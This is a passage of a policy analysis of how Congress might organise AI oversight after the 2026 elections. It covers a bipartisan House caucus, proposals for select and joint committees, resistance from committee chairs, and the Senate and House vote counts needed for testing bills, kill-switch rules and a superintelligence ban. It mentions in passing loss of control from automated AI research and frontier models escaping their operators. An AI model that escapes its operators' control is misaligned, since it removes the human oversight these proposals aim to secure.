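In November, members of both parties launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its co-chairs are Moran and two Democrats, Beyer and George Whitesides of California, according to Lau and colleagues, though the Associated Press described its founders as three Democrats. More than two dozen members had already joined, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus plans to help write bills and, when an AI system malfunctions, to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress.

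A caucus is an informal group with no power to issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. But members can use it to work out their differences before a committee takes up a bill, and Republicans who worry about AI can find colleagues there who agree with them. Its name also fits more than one motive, and Moran has said that "we need AI to flourish."

Other Democrats want a select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject. Bill Foster of Illinois and Lieu have promoted one in the House that would have subpoena power. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan committee on September 9, and Luján made a similar request two weeks later. John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in November, while withholding his endorsement from both candidates to lead the Senate Democrats.

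Luján argues that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane," so no existing committee has to understand the whole problem. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports that he thought task forces and caucuses had helped members learn, but that they couldn't develop lasting expertise or conduct sustained oversight. The record since 2023 supports him on that point, because Schumer's forums and the House task force produced recommendations that the regular committees did not turn into a law.

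*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues for a committee of both chambers. It focuses on the danger of automated AI research and development, which it considers serious and urgent enough to require decisive action. This ties the proposal to loss of control more closely than the senators did. A joint committee could also keep the two chambers from studying the same technical questions separately and reaching incompatible answers.

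Committee leaders could lose authority over AI under any such arrangement. Some incoming Democratic chairs in the House were lobbying against a select panel for this reason, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense." Maria Cantwell, who is in line to succeed him, already has her own framework of standards and audits. The chairs are partly protecting their status, but a new panel would also need months to hire staff and hold hearings, while existing committees could start on bills that members have already drafted.

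Luján tried to reassure the chairs by writing that his committee would "complement, not displace" theirs, but that promise weakens the proposal. If the new committee could only make recommendations, its bills would still have to pass through the committees whose slowness was the reason for creating it. The chairs would have much more reason to fight a committee that could send bills to the floor.

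Support for a select committee is also weak evidence that a member is worried about catastrophe. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong favored one too, because it could "do that work for me" and save the member's staff from studying AI in depth.

On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined to rule out a House panel.

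### The votes in the next Congress

The 120th Congress begins in January 2027, and all three bills will lapse unless their sponsors reintroduce them. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, two more than on the morning after the election, and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
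|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |

A bill that won the votes of all 56 Democrats and only four Republicans would overcome a filibuster, with a gap of 91 points between the parties' rates of support. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators, and the gap would still be 75 points.

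Four Republican votes may not be hard to find. Hawley has sponsored a mandatory testing program, Cruz and Thune worked on a bill with Klobuchar, and Blackburn drafted another testing program. But the four have not all supported the same bill, and some Democrats might defect, including those who want to protect the industry and those who consider a compromise too weak.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances. One would join progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who want to constrain technology companies and the pace of AI development. The other would join pragmatists from both parties who want to strengthen American leadership in AI and speed up its adoption. The center's director, Daniel Castro, has long advocated light regulation, and his division leaves little room for people who favor both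 innovation and strict tests. Lieu and Moran don't fit it well. Lieu calls himself a progressive and Moran a conservative, but Moran is not a populist critic of the industry.

Castro's distinction is more useful for state law, where the two groups of Republicans would ask Democrats for opposite things. Hawley fought to protect state AI laws, and Obernolte wants Congress to override some of them. A federal ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules, might win Obernolte's allies but lose Hawley and many Democrats. A federal floor, which would allow stricter state rules, would have the reverse effect. Hawley's own bill and the Kill Switch Act avoid that choice by largely leaving state law out, but developers would then take on new federal duties without getting relief from state rules in return.

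Trump's veto is the larger obstacle, but he has been inconsistent, so his decision could depend on what a bill contains. The Hindustan Times article reports that he had previously favored kill switches, while warning that burdensome rules could make the country lose its lead. He might therefore be more likely to accept a narrow shutdown requirement than the verification system in the FRONTIER Act, and much more likely to accept it than the superintelligence ban.

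Leaders could instead attach an AI provision to a must-pass bill. In November 2026, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defense authorization bill, after new revelations about the buyers US officials had approved. There was no similar agreement on testing frontier models. The National Law Review expects chip controls and children's online safety to be the bipartisan AI measures most likely to pass, but neither would require developers to check whether their models can help make a pathogen or escape their operators.
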